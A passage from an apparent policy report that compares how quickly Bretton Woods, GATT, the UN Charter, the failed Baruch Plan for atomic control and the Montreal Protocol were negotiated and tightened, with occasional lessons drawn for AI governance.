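The American Bankers Association and the leading New York banks opposed the Fund, and Senator Robert Taft called lending to unstable countries "pouring money down a rat hole". Treasury officials spent about a year giving speeches in its favour. Mikesell went on two coast-to-coast tours, and he admits that he and his colleagues promised far more than the institutions could deliver. He says Congress passed the law in July 1945 because of party loyalty and White's success in linking the Fund and Bank with world peace.

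The Fund's supporters also told different audiences different things. Keynes assured the House of Lords that the Fund was the exact opposite of the gold standard, while White told Congress that it was consistent with a modern gold standard. The charter's ambiguous wording allowed both descriptions and probably helped ratification, but it postponed some hard questions.

Britain put off joining until it had secured a loan from the United States. Negotiations began in September 1945, after the United States had ended lend-lease, its wartime aid programme. Keynes asked for $6 billion, preferably as a gift, and got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest. Parliament approved the loan agreement and British membership together in December, and the charters entered into force on 27 December.

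In March 1946 the members met in Savannah to settle the questions Bretton Woods had left open. Keynes wanted international civil servants to manage the Fund from day to day, while the Americans wanted full-time directors who answered to governments. According to Mikesell, the US government had already made the basic decisions, and it saw less need to consider other delegations' feelings now that the charters were in force.

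The Soviet Union signed the conference's Final Act but decided not to ratify, so it did not become a member. It described the institutions as branches of Wall Street. Mikesell knew of no official explanation at the time, but he suspects that Moscow feared its officials would become less loyal if they worked closely with the West. The Americans had raised the Soviet quota and covered the expected gap in the Bank's capital, and got only a signature in return. Negotiators can produce a text quickly by giving a reluctant government what it asks for, but that government may sign and still not take part.

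The Fund began lending in 1947, but it was too small for the emergency White had designed it to meet. The British loan and then the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for Europe, supplied much of the money instead. The loan required Britain to make sterling convertible within a year, so that foreigners who earned pounds through trade could exchange them for dollars. Britain did so in July 1947, lost reserves rapidly and reversed the decision in August. Fearon's argument that one-sided deals are hard to enforce may apply here, although Britain probably could not have kept to these terms however willing it was. The main Western European currencies became convertible only in December 1958, more than fourteen years after the conference.

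### Was there a founding moment?

*Is the Subprime Crisis a Transformative Event?* (Winecoff, 2010) quotes an article in which Helleiner responds to calls for a new Bretton Woods after the 2008 financial crisis. Helleiner thinks people misread the original conference. He sees it as one part of a long process, because its new ideas had deep roots and putting the agreements into practice was slow and troubled. He says the more liberal financial system that replaced Bretton Woods had no clear founding moment at all.

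Helleiner divides changes in the international financial order into four phases. In a legitimacy crisis, people stop accepting the old order. An interregnum follows, when nothing has replaced it. Governments then agree on new rules in a constitutive phase and put them into effect in an implementation phase. For Bretton Woods, the legitimacy crisis would be the financial collapse of the early 1930s. The interregnum would cover the rest of that decade, including the failed world economic conference in London in 1933. The constitutive phase would run from about 1941 to 1944, and implementation would last until 1958, more than 25 years after the collapse.

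The drafting history supports him on the content of the agreements. The conference changed little of importance in the Joint Statement, and the idea of a development bank was about five years old. But his phases are loose enough to fit almost any institution, since every new order replaces something and takes time to work. They explain the timing of the agreement less well. Congress wouldn't approve a $100 million development bank in 1940, and five years later it voted to join one based on much the same idea, with planned capital of $9.1 billion. The war is the obvious reason for the change.

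Helleiner attributes the conference's success to wartime conditions, concentrated power and agreement among experts across countries, and doubts that anyone could easily recreate that combination. Kahler, in *Bretton Woods Moment*, similarly argues that governments and formal organisations dominated the world economy for a period because economies were closed and regulatory states were unusually strong. The conference also made 44 governments settle their quotas by a fixed date and produced a complete text for legislatures to vote on while the war was still going on, which a gradual process might not have done.

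### The trade treaty that stayed provisional

The attempt to create a similar institution for trade took longer and failed. The Bretton Woods delegates recommended a separate agreement on reducing trade barriers, and in March 1948 a conference in Havana adopted the charter of an International Trade Organization. The US Senate never approved the charter, and President Truman stopped seeking approval in 1950. By then the war had been over for several years, and American business groups disliked many of the charter's exceptions and compromises. Other governments had little reason to join without the largest trading country, so the organisation never opened. Congress might have rejected the charter in 1945 too, but the Fund and the Bank had the advantage of reaching Congress before the war ended.

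While the governments in the 1947 trade round were still preparing the charter, they negotiated tariff cuts among themselves. They attached the cuts to a shorter treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they expected the new organisation to take over. They didn't want to wait for the charter, because importers and exporters would put off business once they heard that tariffs were about to fall. A small group including the United States and Britain therefore agreed to apply the GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948, and the others followed.

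A separate protocol made this politically possible. Governments had to follow many of the GATT's rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they could join without first asking their legislatures to repeal anything. The US president could accept it under powers Congress had already given him to negotiate tariff cuts. Any government could also leave on sixty days' notice, far less than treaties usually require.

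The GATT never formally entered into force. Governments applied it provisionally for 47 years, through eight rounds of trade talks, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The quick start made the rules weaker, since some countries kept protectionist laws from before 1948 that the treaty would otherwise have forbidden. The GATT also had no legal provision for its own staff, and its secretariat formally belonged throughout to an interim commission preparing for the International Trade Organization.

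## Why did the UN Charter succeed quickly and atomic control fail?

In June 1945, fifty countries signed the Charter of the United Nations after a nine-week conference in San Francisco. Eighteen months later, a UN commission approved a plan to put atomic energy under international control, but it was never carried out because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept it. Largely the same powers dominated both negotiations, and both began with a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow, so their starting points are comparable.

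| Date | UN Charter | Months | Atomic control | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 30 October 1943: Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States declare that they will found a general security organisation | 0 | Late December 1945: American, British and Soviet ministers agree on a UN atomic energy commission | 0 |
| First serious draft | July 1944: the United States sends proposals to the other three | about 9 | 14 June 1946: the United States presents the Baruch Plan | about 6 |
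| Agreement | 26 June 1945 | about 20 | None | |
| Entry into force | 24 October 1945 | about 24 | None | |
| First operation | 10 January 1946: the General Assembly meets in London | about 26 | None; governments suspend the talks in November 1949 | about 47 |

The United Nations took 26 months, slightly over the two-year limit for a fast institution. It took longer if we count from when Washington set its own officials to work, as it did for Bretton Woods. President Roosevelt approved a State Department committee on postwar policy in December 1941, 42 months before the Charter was agreed and 48 months before the organisation opened.

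### Settling the core first

By the summer of 1943, a small State Department staff under the economist Leo Pasvolsky had drafted a constitution for the new organisation. The US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations after the First World War, so in the spring of 1944 Secretary of State Cordell Hull went through the plan with eight senators from both parties before he showed it to any other government.

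The four powers then worked out the main structure at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, between 21 August and 7 October 1944. Even this small meeting had to be held in two parts, because the Soviet Union was not at war with Japan and would not sit down with China. The delegations agreed that a Security Council with a few permanent members would deal with threats to peace, while an Assembly of all members would discuss issues and make recommendations. They could not agree on how the Council should vote. Each wanted permanent members to have a veto over the use of force, but the Soviet Union also wanted a permanent member to keep its veto in disputes it was involved in.

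Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled how the Security Council would vote at Yalta in February 1945. Any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide a procedural matter. Every other decision needed seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. A state involved in a dispute could not vote on proposals for settling it peacefully, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions or military action against itself.

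The United States, like the Soviet Union, wanted the veto. According to the historian Ruth Russell, quoted in *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, American experts spent a long time looking for a formula that would let the Security Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into action without American consent, and did not expect Congress to allow it either. The veto kept the stakes of the negotiation low because no great power had to fear that the new organisation would act against it.

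Smaller states had no part in these bargains and disliked the result. At San Francisco, Australia led an attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. The great powers answered that there would be no organisation without the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the text to make the point. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

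The threat worked because it was believable and because small countries preferred an unequal organisation that included all the great powers to another League without the United States. The smaller states also won some changes. The Assembly gained the right to discuss almost any subject, and Latin American governments got an explicit right of collective self-defence.

Late in the conference, the Soviet delegation nearly reopened the great powers' bargain by claiming that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. President Truman asked an envoy already in Moscow to raise the issue with Stalin, who overruled his delegation within days.

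The US Senate approved the Charter on 28 July by 89 votes to 2. To take effect, the Charter needed ratification by all five permanent members (the four powers and France) and by a majority of the other signatories. It reached that threshold less than four months after the signing, compared with seventeen months for the Bretton Woods charters.

Governments began preparing the United Nations before they had ratified the Charter. On the day they signed it, they also signed a short agreement that took effect at once and created a Preparatory Commission. Its fourteen-country executive committee began work in London in August 1945, before the organisation legally existed. The Commission wrote provisional rules of procedure, an agenda and staff rules, and planned a first budget. The Assembly could therefore start work eleven weeks after the Charter entered into force. The IAEA later used the same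 method.

### A plan in eight weeks

The Assembly's first resolution, on 24 January 1946, set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission within a month of the Moscow meeting. Its members were those of the Security Council plus Canada. Governments created it this quickly partly by accepting competing conditions. According to Wu, the Americans insisted that the Commission work in stages, completing each before it began the next. The Soviet Union agreed in return for a close link between the Commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto.

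The United States also drafted a plan for atomic control quickly. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, as chairman. They started on 23 January and finished on 16 March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, argued that banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check would not be enough.

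Atomic energy was difficult to control because producing fuel for a power station and material for a bomb involve many of the same steps. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and know as much about the work as the people doing it. One uranium plant of the type then in use would require about 300 inspectors, who would check instruments and question staff of any rank. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else.

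The proposed international Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, while national governments could do other atomic work under licence. This would have made inspection much simpler, because any dangerous plant run by a government would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize them all if the system collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the UN Charter imposed nothing so binding or intrusive on its members.

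The plan contained at least one serious mistake. It would have given governments "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that no such fuel is technically possible. Doubts arose almost immediately. The government published the report on 28 March, and by 9 April a group of Manhattan Project scientists had met to review whether denaturing would work, according to a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). A fast agreement might have written the mistake into a treaty.

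Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American position. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but gave private industry more of the mining and added guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. OSTI's *international control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the consultants had left enforcement out so as not to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. On 14 June, Baruch told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different proposal.

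### Who goes first?

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creating the authority, then a survey of raw materials | A convention banning atomic weapons |
| Destruction of existing bombs | At a later stage, with no date | Within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by the authority | Left to national governments |
| Checking compliance | Built into the system from the start | For a committee to work out |
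| Punishment | By the Security Council, without a veto | Under national laws, with the Council's veto intact |

Under the American order of steps, the Soviet Union would have been exposed if the process stopped halfway. It would have opened its territory and shown where its uranium was while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether anyone else was building them.

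The Americans had military reasons for wanting controls in place before they gave up their bombs. Wu reports that Vannevar Bush, a science adviser on Acheson's committee, thought the bomb had become the country's main source of military power, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

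Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that the last stage would ever come. American officials promised to destroy their bombs once safeguards were working, but never defined what would count as working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the stages as a hidden American veto, since the United States would give up little at first and could stop at any time. Barnard and colleagues had required that any plan leave a country like the United States relatively secure if the plan failed.

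Smaller stages, with each side giving up a little at a time, might have reduced these risks, but they couldn't have removed the imbalance. Even after destroying its last bomb, the United States would have kept the experience of building one, while the Soviet Union would have stopped before gaining that experience.

Much of the public argument concerned the veto. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto on atomic matters, a protection the United States had insisted on for itself a year earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value here, because the only real penalty for building a bomb was war, and governments could go to war without the Security Council's permission. If they are right, Baruch had little to gain from his demand, which allowed the Soviet Union to reject the plan in the name of defending the Charter.

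At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. At San Francisco, a majority of that size would have carried any amendment. But a control system without the Soviet Union would have been useless, and the Soviet Union could veto the report in the Security Council. The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission produced two more reports, and in the last one, in May 1948, its majority admitted that the Commission had reached a stalemate.

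### Three explanations

The most familiar explanation is that the wartime alliance had broken down by the time atomic control was proposed. When the Charter was negotiated in the spring of 1945, the powers were still fighting a common war, and Washington wanted Soviet help against Japan. In early 1946, while Lilienthal's group was writing its plan for atomic control, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "iron curtain" speech.

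The end of the wartime alliance made bargaining harder, but it can't explain the failure of atomic control by itself. The allies were already quarrelling over Poland when the San Francisco conference opened, and they still finished the Charter. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the IAEA's statute in October 1956, during the Cold War. That statute did not require either of them to give up weapons or open its military plants.

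The American monopoly on the bomb better explains the dispute over the order of steps. The Charter took nothing away from any great power, whereas atomic control would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to give up its chance to catch up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

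The American monopoly also meant that neither government had much to lose in the short run by delaying, although Baruch warned the Commission that to delay might be to die. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ran from five to twenty-five years, so Washington thought it had time to insist on its terms. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and each month of talks brought it closer to having one. Neither side therefore had much reason to concede. The Charter's negotiators had a deadline, because they wanted the organisation in place before the war ended and the allies lost their main reason to cooperate.

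The first Soviet test ended the American monopoly in August 1949, but governments still suspended the Commission's work that November. This suggests that the monopoly wasn't the only obstacle to agreement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sides were still far from equal, with more than a hundred bombs in the United States and a Soviet arsenal that had barely been started.

Later agreements suggest that intrusive inspection, which the UN Charter did not require, was an obstacle in its own right. The United States and the Soviet Union were much closer to equal by the time they reached their first nuclear arms agreements, but they still avoided sending inspectors into each other's territory. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory, and both sides checked the missile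 limits of 1972 largely by satellite. They did not sign a treaty with regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

However, the US monopoly on the bomb probably made inspection harder for the Soviet Union to accept, since the weaker side had more to hide. Wu mentions the argument that foreign staff in the Soviet Union could have found strengths to attack and weaknesses to exploit. In 1946 they might also have found the Soviet bomb programme.

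Nobody can say how much each of the three conditions contributed, because there are only two negotiations to compare and all three changed between them. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Still, inspection and the unequal starting positions, unlike the state of the alliance, explain why the powers could agree on a council and later on the IAEA but not on this plan.

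### Did either side want a deal?

Several historians doubt that atomic control could have succeeded. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, months before the UN Atomic Energy Commission existed. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up American ones. David Holloway quotes this in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Gromyko spoke with hindsight, so his certainty deserves some caution, but the date of the crash programme supports him.

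The cables show that Moscow's position did change. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his side was conducting a "passive defence" and seemed to oppose any form of verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved this two days later. But the new bodies would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted a coherent alternative to the American plan so that Washington would gain nothing politically from its atomic monopoly. He doesn't take the change as evidence that Stalin thought a deal was possible, or even desirable.

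American intentions were mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that Lilienthal's group believed its plan could work, but conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. In July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini. Wu finds that American planners had hardly discussed what the Soviet Union might accept, even before Baruch took over. American officials had bargained with Moscow over the Charter for most of a year before the San Francisco conference, but Baruch presented his plan at a public meeting.

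The Soviet Union might have tolerated foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu mentions this suggestion but treats it as impossible to prove.

The two sides could still agree when an agreement committed them to nothing. On 14 December 1946, about two weeks before the Commission's vote, a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments. The Americans had written the draft, and most of the changes Molotov wanted went into it. The resolution urged the Security Council to speed up its work on keeping atomic weapons out of national arsenals, but it bound no one and set no dates. Fearon's argument implies that governments will agree to vague text like this when they do not expect anyone to enforce a deal.

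## How does the Montreal Protocol tighten its rules so quickly?

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and harms crops. Governments worried most about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs from the middle of 1998. By November 1992 they had agreed that developed countries would stop using them from January 1996, two and a half years before the halving was originally due. They could move this quickly partly because the treaty lets its parties (the states bound by it) tighten an existing limit at a meeting, without having to ratify the change.

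### From a warning to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs were harming the ozone layer. Three years later the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for research and monitoring, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on any chemical. They had tried to agree on limits, but the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban uses such as spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity.

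Governments called for a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, at Vienna in March 1985. The "ozone hole", which people often credit with starting the negotiations, was reported only in May, when scientists from the British Antarctic Survey wrote that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. UNEP's Governing Council gave the formal mandate on 23 May, according to the conference's official record, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). The British paper had appeared a week earlier.

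| Date | Event | Months since the trigger | Same stage for the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | May 1985: British scientists report the ozone hole, and UNEP gives the mandate for a protocol | 0 | 0 |
| First serious draft | December 1986: formal talks open in Geneva with drafts from several governments | about 18 | about 20 |
| Agreement | 16 September 1987 | about 28 | about 34 |
| Entry into force | 1 January 1989 | about 43 | about 44 |
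| First operation | May 1989: the parties meet for the first time, in Helsinki | about 47 | about 46 |

By this measure, the original treaty wasn't fast. Negotiations took 28 months, the same as the average Moser and Rose found for regional trade agreements, and the whole process took about as long as setting up the IAEA. The agreement came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

The final conference in Montreal, attended by 55 states and the European Community, lasted only three days. As at Bretton Woods, officials had done most of the work beforehand, and the delegates started from the seventh revised draft. Some important points were still open. Even the draft's title had brackets around the words "and Other Ozone Depleting Substances", because governments hadn't settled whether to cover anything besides CFCs. In another draft text from UNEP, the 50 per cent cut was due either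 eight or ten years after entry into force. Governments finally agreed on July 1998, nine and a half years after entry into force.

To take effect, the treaty needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, so it could not start without most of the large consumers. The European Community and several of its members ratified on the same day, 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the target date.

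### What governments didn't know when they signed

When the delegates met in Montreal, scientists accepted that the ozone hole was growing quickly but still debated whether nature or industrial chemicals were responsible, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. Research aircraft were flying through the hole during the meeting to find out. Two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced their first results, which pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs.

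The figures in the treaty were also uncertain. The treaty defines a country's consumption of a chemical as its production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by how much it damages ozone compared with CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. A tonne of CFC-12 counts as one tonne, for example, and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of the first and 50 of the second would have a total of 130, and could choose which to cut as long as the total fell. A note in the original text, published in Britain as HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), describes these weights as estimates that the parties would review and revise.

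Governments dealt with some of their doubts by making decisions they could reverse. The 50 per cent cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that thought the science was weak could therefore sign and hope to cancel the cut later, though it would need that majority to do so.

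The negotiators also left enforcement for later. The parties were to decide at their first meeting how to identify and treat a country that broke the rules. They adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992. In the atomic talks, by contrast, Baruch had insisted on settling punishment from the start. Ozone negotiators could wait because a country that secretly made some extra CFCs would gain a little money rather than the decisive military advantage that a secret bomb might bring.

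The Soviet delegate complained that some articles had taken shape only in the last few days and asked for changes at the first meeting. His government signed in December 1987, three months after most other large producers.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the treaty in two ways. An adjustment tightens or otherwise changes the limits on a chemical the treaty already controls, and it binds all parties without new ratification. An amendment can make almost any other change, such as adding a new chemical or creating a fund, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

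Under Article 2(9), an adjustment must be based on a scientific and technical assessment. The secretariat sends the proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach a consensus and can vote only if all efforts fail. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official copy of the treaty, then notifies the parties of the decision, which normally takes effect six months after the notice.

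An adjustment takes effect six months after the parties are notified of it, and the notice goes out some time after the meeting. In 1995, for example, the parties adopted adjustments in Vienna on 7 December. The notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), is dated 5 February 1996, so the changes took effect on 5 August, eight months after the vote. Proposals also require six months' notice before the meeting, so a new limit takes at least a year to go from proposal to law.

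Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The largest consumers could therefore block a change together, no matter how many smaller consumers supported it. Developing countries could vote, but they consumed too little to have much blocking power.

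In June 1990, the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority in the London Amendment (UNEP's *Annex II*, 1990). An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes, but these must include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for later deadlines and a majority of the other parties.

Suppose 100 parties vote, 60 of them developing countries and 40 developed. An adjustment needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. If all 60 developing countries and ten developed ones vote in favour, it has 70 votes but fails. It also fails if all 40 developed countries and 27 developing ones support it. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, but no single state can.

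In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule probably matters mainly as a threat. A government that holds out alone knows that the others can outvote it. In the bargaining models, delay helps a government only if the others may eventually give in, and they don't have to give in when they can outvote it.

An outvoted government can't easily avoid the tighter rules either. It can't make a reservation, which is a statement that exempts a state from part of a treaty. It can withdraw from the treaty, but only after four years under the controls and with a year's notice.

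### From a 50 per cent cut to zero

The percentages below are limits on developed countries' annual consumption of the five original CFCs, compared with 1986.

| Decision | Main content | Adopted | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original treaty | CFCs at 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | about 15 |
| London adjustments | CFCs at 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000 | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | about 8 |
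| London Amendment | Ten more CFCs and two solvents; a fund; the new voting rule | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | about 25 |
| Copenhagen adjustments | CFCs at 25% from 1994 and zero from 1996 | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | about 10 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | Three more groups of chemicals, including HCFCs, a common substitute for CFCs | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | about 19 |

Both of the big changes to the CFC limits were adjustments. The new 1994 limit became law on 22 September 1993, a little over three months before it applied. Companies had known about it since the meeting in November 1992, so they had just over a year to prepare. If the changes had been amendments, the 1994 limit would have been due to start more than five months before the Copenhagen Amendment took effect.

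Under the 1987 schedule, a developed country could have used a total of 11.75 times its 1986 consumption between July 1989 and the end of 2005, and half its 1986 consumption every year after that. The London schedule lowered the total to 6.95 times 1986 consumption, and the Copenhagen schedule lowered it to 5 times. These totals leave out uses that the parties later agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers, and some extra production that the treaty allowed for developing countries.

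An adjustment doesn't have to tighten every limit. UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) replaced the paragraph that required a 20 per cent cut from July 1993, so the limit stayed at 100 per cent until the end of 1994. Governments gave up a small early cut and got a much larger one soon afterwards. They also promised to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up, and they sped it up that year in Copenhagen. Under UNEP's *Annex I* (1992), developed countries would stop using halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers, from 1994 and CFCs from 1996.

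The two London decisions show how much ratification slows change. The parties adopted the adjustments and the amendment on the same day, but the adjustments took effect seventeen months earlier. The amendment needed only twenty ratifications, yet it missed its target date of 1 January 1992, and it then bound only the countries that had ratified it. The last countries did not finish ratifying the treaty's first four amendments until 2014, whereas each adjustment to the CFC limits took effect for every party on the same day.

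Adjustments apply only to chemicals a country has already agreed to control. When the parties moved up the phase-out date for carbon tetrachloride, one of the solvents added by the London Amendment, the new date bound only countries that had ratified that amendment. A clause in the original protocol had seemed to offer a quicker way to add chemicals, by a two-thirds vote, but the London Amendment deleted it. Governments were willing to be outvoted on how fast to cut a chemical, but apparently not on which chemicals to cut. Adjustable thresholds for AI would probably face the same limit, since governments would first have to agree on what to measure.

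### Why governments kept agreeing

A procedure for tightening rules is useful only if governments want to tighten them. Several features of the Montreal Protocol made governments more likely to want this, though we can't tell from the evidence exactly how much each one contributed.

One reason is that the Protocol set a timetable for reviewing the evidence. The parties had to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they had to appoint panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, which would report within a year. The first reports appeared in 1989, in time for the 1990 London meeting. This schedule brought the controls up for review whether or not anything alarming had happened, whereas in Kingdon's account of policy-making, a proposal usually has to wait until a problem becomes urgent.

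The science also became clearer, which a treaty cannot guarantee. In March 1988, a large international review led by NASA concluded that CFCs were already depleting the ozone layer. If the panels had found the danger smaller than people thought, the same timetable would have helped governments weaken the limits.

Industry changed its position at about the same time. American producers had fought regulation for years, but in September 1986 their main lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, accepted the idea of an international limit. This was partly because they feared strict American rules that their foreign competitors wouldn't have to follow. The Alliance, DuPont's Canadian company and several other industry groups sent observers to Montreal, as did Greenpeace and the US Air Force. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

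Substitutes made a strict limit much less expensive. In the war-of-attrition model, they reduced the value of winning better terms, so governments had less reason to hold out. The treaty itself encouraged these substitutes, so it would be misleading to attribute its success to substitutes that already existed. Companies had little reason to develop or sell more expensive chemicals while CFCs were legal and cheap. The 1987 limits created a market for the substitutes, which then made it easier to tighten the treaty.

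The case of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, suggests how important substitutes were. Its official damage rating was 0.7, not far below that of the main CFCs, but farmers had fewer good replacements for it. At the Copenhagen meeting, governments agreed to end CFC use in just over three years but only to freeze methyl bromide at its 1991 level, and they exempted its use to treat goods in quarantine and before shipment (UNEP's *Annex III* (1992)). The comparison isn't perfect because the science on methyl bromide was also newer, but the same parties, using the same procedures, moved much more slowly when a ban would have been harder to adapt to.

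### The cost of staying out

A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken business from those inside it. The parties therefore agreed to stop importing controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. They also planned to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption, so those exports counted against its allowance. The London Amendment banned them altogether.

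These rules also put pressure on countries that had joined the treaty but were slow to ratify an amendment. Under the London text, a country that hasn't accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it belongs to the original treaty. A country that refused to ratify could therefore lose access to supplies. The rules exempted any non-party that the parties found to be following the controls anyway, so they mainly penalized countries that didn't comply.

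Trade limits work best when a treaty already includes most of the large markets. The Montreal Protocol's members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals from the day it took effect, so other countries had to either join or trade mainly with one another. If a similar treaty began with only a third of the market, its trade limits might hurt its members more than the countries outside.

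Developing countries needed different terms because they used small amounts of CFCs and expected to use more as people bought refrigerators. The 1987 treaty gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, and its consumption could grow up to that level during those years. China took part in the Montreal conference and India sent observers, but neither signed. Both wanted money and technology in return for joining.

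The London Amendment gave them both, at least on paper. It created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in complying. For instance, if a factory has to replace equipment that uses CFCs, the fund can pay for the part of the conversion that the factory would not otherwise have needed. The two groups have equal representation on the fund's executive committee, and a spending decision needs the same double majority as an adjustment.

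The amendment also tied the two promises together by stating that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that can't comply because the help hasn't arrived can notify the secretariat, and the others can't start proceedings against it until the parties have considered its case. This made the treaty less binding but easier to accept.

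The parties set up an interim fund that began operating in 1991, more than a year before the London Amendment entered into force, and made it permanent in 1993. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with a further $80 million if China and India joined the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Adjustments legally bind everyone, but the ten-year delay means that they don't affect all countries at the same time. Governments agreed in Copenhagen that tighter limits would apply to developing countries only after a separate review, due by 1995. Developing countries stopped using CFCs in 2010, fourteen years after developed ones. The very fast schedule was easier to agree on because it applied at first to a few dozen rich countries that could afford the substitutes.

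### Was Kigali quick?

The treaty's deal to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) was not fast, although people describe it that way. HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Parties meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce them in October 2016.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper, use the Kigali Amendment as an example of an "off-the-shelf" agreement. They point out that a complete American-led draft existed years before the politics allowed a deal, and argue that governments could then act on it relatively quickly. (They describe the result as an agreement on protecting the ozone layer, but it was mainly about the climate.)

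| Date | Event | Years since the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Micronesia and Mauritius propose adding HFCs to the treaty; the United States, Canada and Mexico follow with their own proposal later that year | 0 |
| November 2015 | The parties agree in Dubai to work towards an amendment | about 6.5 |
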